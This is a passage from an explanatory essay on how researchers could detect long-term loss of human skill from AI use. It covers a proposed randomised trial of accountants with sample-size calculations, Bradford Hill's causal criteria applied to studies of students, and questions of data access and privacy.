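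A monitoring programme would give the same test to a new sample of, say, 12-year-olds every year. It would have to keep the scoring fixed, because test publishers often reset the average to 100 when they update their norms, and that could hide a decline across a whole generation.

Researchers can use dated archives to reconstruct a baseline that nobody measured at the time. An exam board could take essays that pupils wrote by hand in 2019 and 2026, remove the dates and have the same examiners mark both sets. Researchers also need archives of old AI models. If a decline appears in 2028, they will want to test the chatbots people were using in 2026, which companies may have withdrawn.

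Monitoring can reveal a decline but rarely its cause. Parikh and colleagues recommend comparing countries with different rules on AI, which would help identify the cause. If scores began to fall in different years in different countries, each time soon after AI use had spread there, the pandemic would be a less likely explanation.

### A one-year trial of professionals

A trial could test whether a year of AI use lowers professionals' unaided performance. Accountants would be a good group to study because experts can agree on the answers to many of their problems. The trial would recruit accountants with at least three years' experience, so that any loss would be deskilling and not a failure to learn. It would leave out people who already use AI for much of their work, since those assigned to stop using it might regain lost skill.

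The researchers would randomly assign whole teams, rather than individuals, to three groups, because an accountant without AI might otherwise get its answers from a colleague who has it. The first group would have no AI, the second would have it for a randomly chosen half of its cases, and the third would have it for all of its cases. The researchers would use firms' records and regular questionnaires to measure how much people actually used AI, including at home.

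Everyone would take a supervised two-hour test without AI at the start and after 3, 6 and 12 months. The test would include ordinary cases, finished work with planted errors, and a short lesson on an unfamiliar rule followed by questions. The researchers would prepare several versions and give them in random order, so that a harder version wouldn't be mistaken for a decline in skill. They would pay for correct answers and record which questions people attempted, to distinguish lost skill from giving up. A shorter test with AI would show whether accountants did better work with AI than before, which matters to clients.

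After 12 months, everybody would work without AI for eight weeks and take the unaided test again after four and eight weeks.

To separate the effects of AI use from those of model updates, half of the teams with AI would use one unchanging open-weight model all year, and the other half would get updates as companies released them. If unaided scores fell in the teams whose model never changed, updates could not be the cause. Scores from the updated teams would show whether the result also applied to current products.

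To limit dropouts, the researchers would pay all three groups equally, and for taking tests rather than for obeying the rules. They would invite everyone to the final tests, including people who had broken the rules or left their firm, and count each person in their original group. They would also report how much worse the missing people would have had to do to change the conclusion.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. If d is that effect in standard deviations, a study with an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level needs about

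2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, and one of 0.02 takes about 39,000.

These figures assume a simple comparison of two groups in which everyone cooperates. The trial of accountants needs several adjustments, which the table applies one after another. The assumptions are plausible guesses.

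| Adjustment | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| None (effect of 0.1) | 1,570 |
| Starting scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, which removes about half of the random variation | 800 |
| Members of a ten-person team resemble each other slightly (a correlation of 0.05) | 1,160 |
| Rule-breaking shrinks the difference in AI use by a fifth | 1,810 |
| One person in five drops out | 2,270 |

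The three groups would need about 6,800 people in total, slightly fewer than took part in the experiment Dillon and colleagues report, so the trial is large but feasible. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take 25 times as many people, or about 170,000. Even a company that can contact its users directly would struggle to recruit that many. Meta once invited 10.6 million Facebook users to a study in which people gave up the site, but its main analysis included only 19,857, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025).

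### What would confirm accumulation, and what would refute it

The table shows the simple carry-over model's predictions for the accountants. Each figure is the gap in unaided scores between the group with AI for every case and the group without it, as a share of the gap at 12 months.

| Carried over from one day to the next | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | After 8 weeks without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
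| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 61% | 86% | 100% | 57% |
| 99.9% | 28% | 54% | 100% | 95% |

Before the trial began, the researchers would publish how they would interpret each result. They would regard lasting accumulation as confirmed only if the gap grew between months 3 and 12, was larger in the group that had AI for every case than in the group that had it for half, and remained after the washout.

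Other results would refute all or part of the claim:

- If the gap at 12 months were close to zero, the trial would rule out a loss of 0.1 standard deviations or more, because its margin of error would be about 0.07.
- If the gap were as large at 3 months as at 12, AI would have done harm that stopped growing early.
- If the gap grew but closed during the washout, harm would have accumulated but not permanently.
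- If the groups with AI scored higher without it, they would have learned from it.

Growth in the gap would be harder to detect than the gap itself. With 99% carried over each day, 39% of the final gap appears after month 3. If the final gap were 0.1, it would grow by only about 0.04 after month 3, which is too little for this trial to detect reliably. The final gap would have to be about 0.3 before the researchers could expect to detect growth. Effects in schools have been larger, but experienced accountants may lose skill more slowly than students fail to gain it. A final gap between 0.1 and 0.3 might therefore show that there is harm, but not whether it accumulates.

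A study that found no loss after one year would not rule out a loss after ten years. But anyone who still expected that loss would have to explain why so little of it had appeared in the first year.

### Combining partial evidence

Scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning anyone to smoke for 30 years. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had done some of that research, listed nine things to consider when deciding whether an association is causal. The table applies them to the claim that students who leave their schoolwork to AI do worse when they work without it.

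| Consideration | Question | Evidence on schoolwork |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Very large in the Chinese county, perhaps suspiciously so |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Harm in Turkey and China, but a benefit among American undergraduates who mostly used AI for explanations |
| Specificity | Is the effect confined to where one would expect it? | On ALEKS, scores fell for problems that students can paste into a chatbot, relative to those they can't |
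| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes in the experiments, and users in the Chinese county had normal marks beforehand |
| Gradient | Does more exposure have a larger effect? | Yes in the Chinese county, but students chose their own dose |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, since students practise less |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else we know? | Mostly, since practice helps people learn, but good tutoring can save time without harm |
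| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Yes in Turkey, but nobody has tested whether students recover |
| Analogy | Do similar things have similar effects? | Accountants lost skills to older software, though many tools cause no serious loss |

Hill did not intend the list as a test that a claim passes by meeting a set number of criteria. Only temporality is strictly necessary, since a cause can't come after its effect. Analogy is weak evidence because almost anything resembles something harmful. Zittrain's comparison with asbestos, for instance, meets the analogy criterion without any data on AI.

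The list is most useful for finding studies with different weaknesses. The Turkish experiment was short, but self-selection can't explain its result, while the Chinese records cover 30 months of students who did select themselves. To dismiss both, a sceptic needs a separate explanation for each, which is less likely than a single flaw that affects both.

Evidence that AI does harm is evidence of cumulative harm only if the harm increases with the duration of use as well as the amount. The relevant experiment includes a washout, a period in which participants stop using AI. Null findings need the same scrutiny, as the Munich result shows. Students who had used AI learned no more than the others, with differences of 0.07 and 0.01 standard deviations in the direction of harm. But the analysis included only 275 students in three groups, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 standard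 deviations in either direction.

### Who holds the data

AI companies have records of how much each person uses their products, and which versions. Schools, employers and exam boards have records of how well people perform. To study cumulative harm, researchers have to link the two sets of records for the same people.

The simplest way to run such a study is to work with a company, but the company then controls what researchers see. Bloom and Moore never see individual records because the firm's own team runs their analysis code and sends back totals. This protects employees' privacy, but outsiders can't check the underlying data. The firm also ran the experiment before the study appeared in a public registry in May 2026, so registration couldn't stop anyone from choosing outcomes after seeing the results. A company might also agree to publish only studies it expects to be flattering.

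Researchers can get usage records without the company's help if users donate their own. In the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of 442 people shared data on their ChatGPT use. The quarter who didn't may have been the heaviest users or just the people most concerned about privacy.

Regulators can also require access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also be studying "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. A study of AI summaries in a large search engine could qualify fairly easily. Access to chatbot records is less certain, because it depends on whether regulators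 classify the chatbot as a platform or search engine. A gradual loss of writing skill may not count as a systemic risk.

Parikh and colleagues want governments to go further and require companies to share data, as drug companies must report on the safety of medicines after they go on sale. They also propose registries of AI exposure, modelled on the networks that track drugs' side effects. Those networks rely partly on doctors and patients to report suspected reactions. Such reports could work for a sudden mental health crisis after weeks of conversations. Li and colleagues suggest letting users report a whole sequence of messages without identifying one that did the damage. But people won't report losing a skill if they haven't noticed the loss. To detect slow harm, a registry would have to enrol people before anything went wrong and test all of them at intervals, including those who felt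 fine.

Such a registry would hold intimate information, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Li and colleagues warn that collecting this information as a safety measure could create a new risk. They recommend collecting as little as possible, with consent, and keeping it for a limited time. The trial of accountants would need only the time of each use, the model version and the type of task. Software could sort the conversations by task and then delete the text, but researchers could not then correct the sorting or study a new question that depended on what people had written.

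Every safeguard also takes time. If the trial of accountants started in January 2027 with its participants already recruited, the last test would be in March 2028. Negotiations with firms and approval by ethics committees could easily add a year. Meanwhile, many people will form habits, and children will finish school years they can't repeat. Researchers could lose less by waiting if they gave unaided tests now, before they settle the rest of the design, because they can't collect a baseline later.
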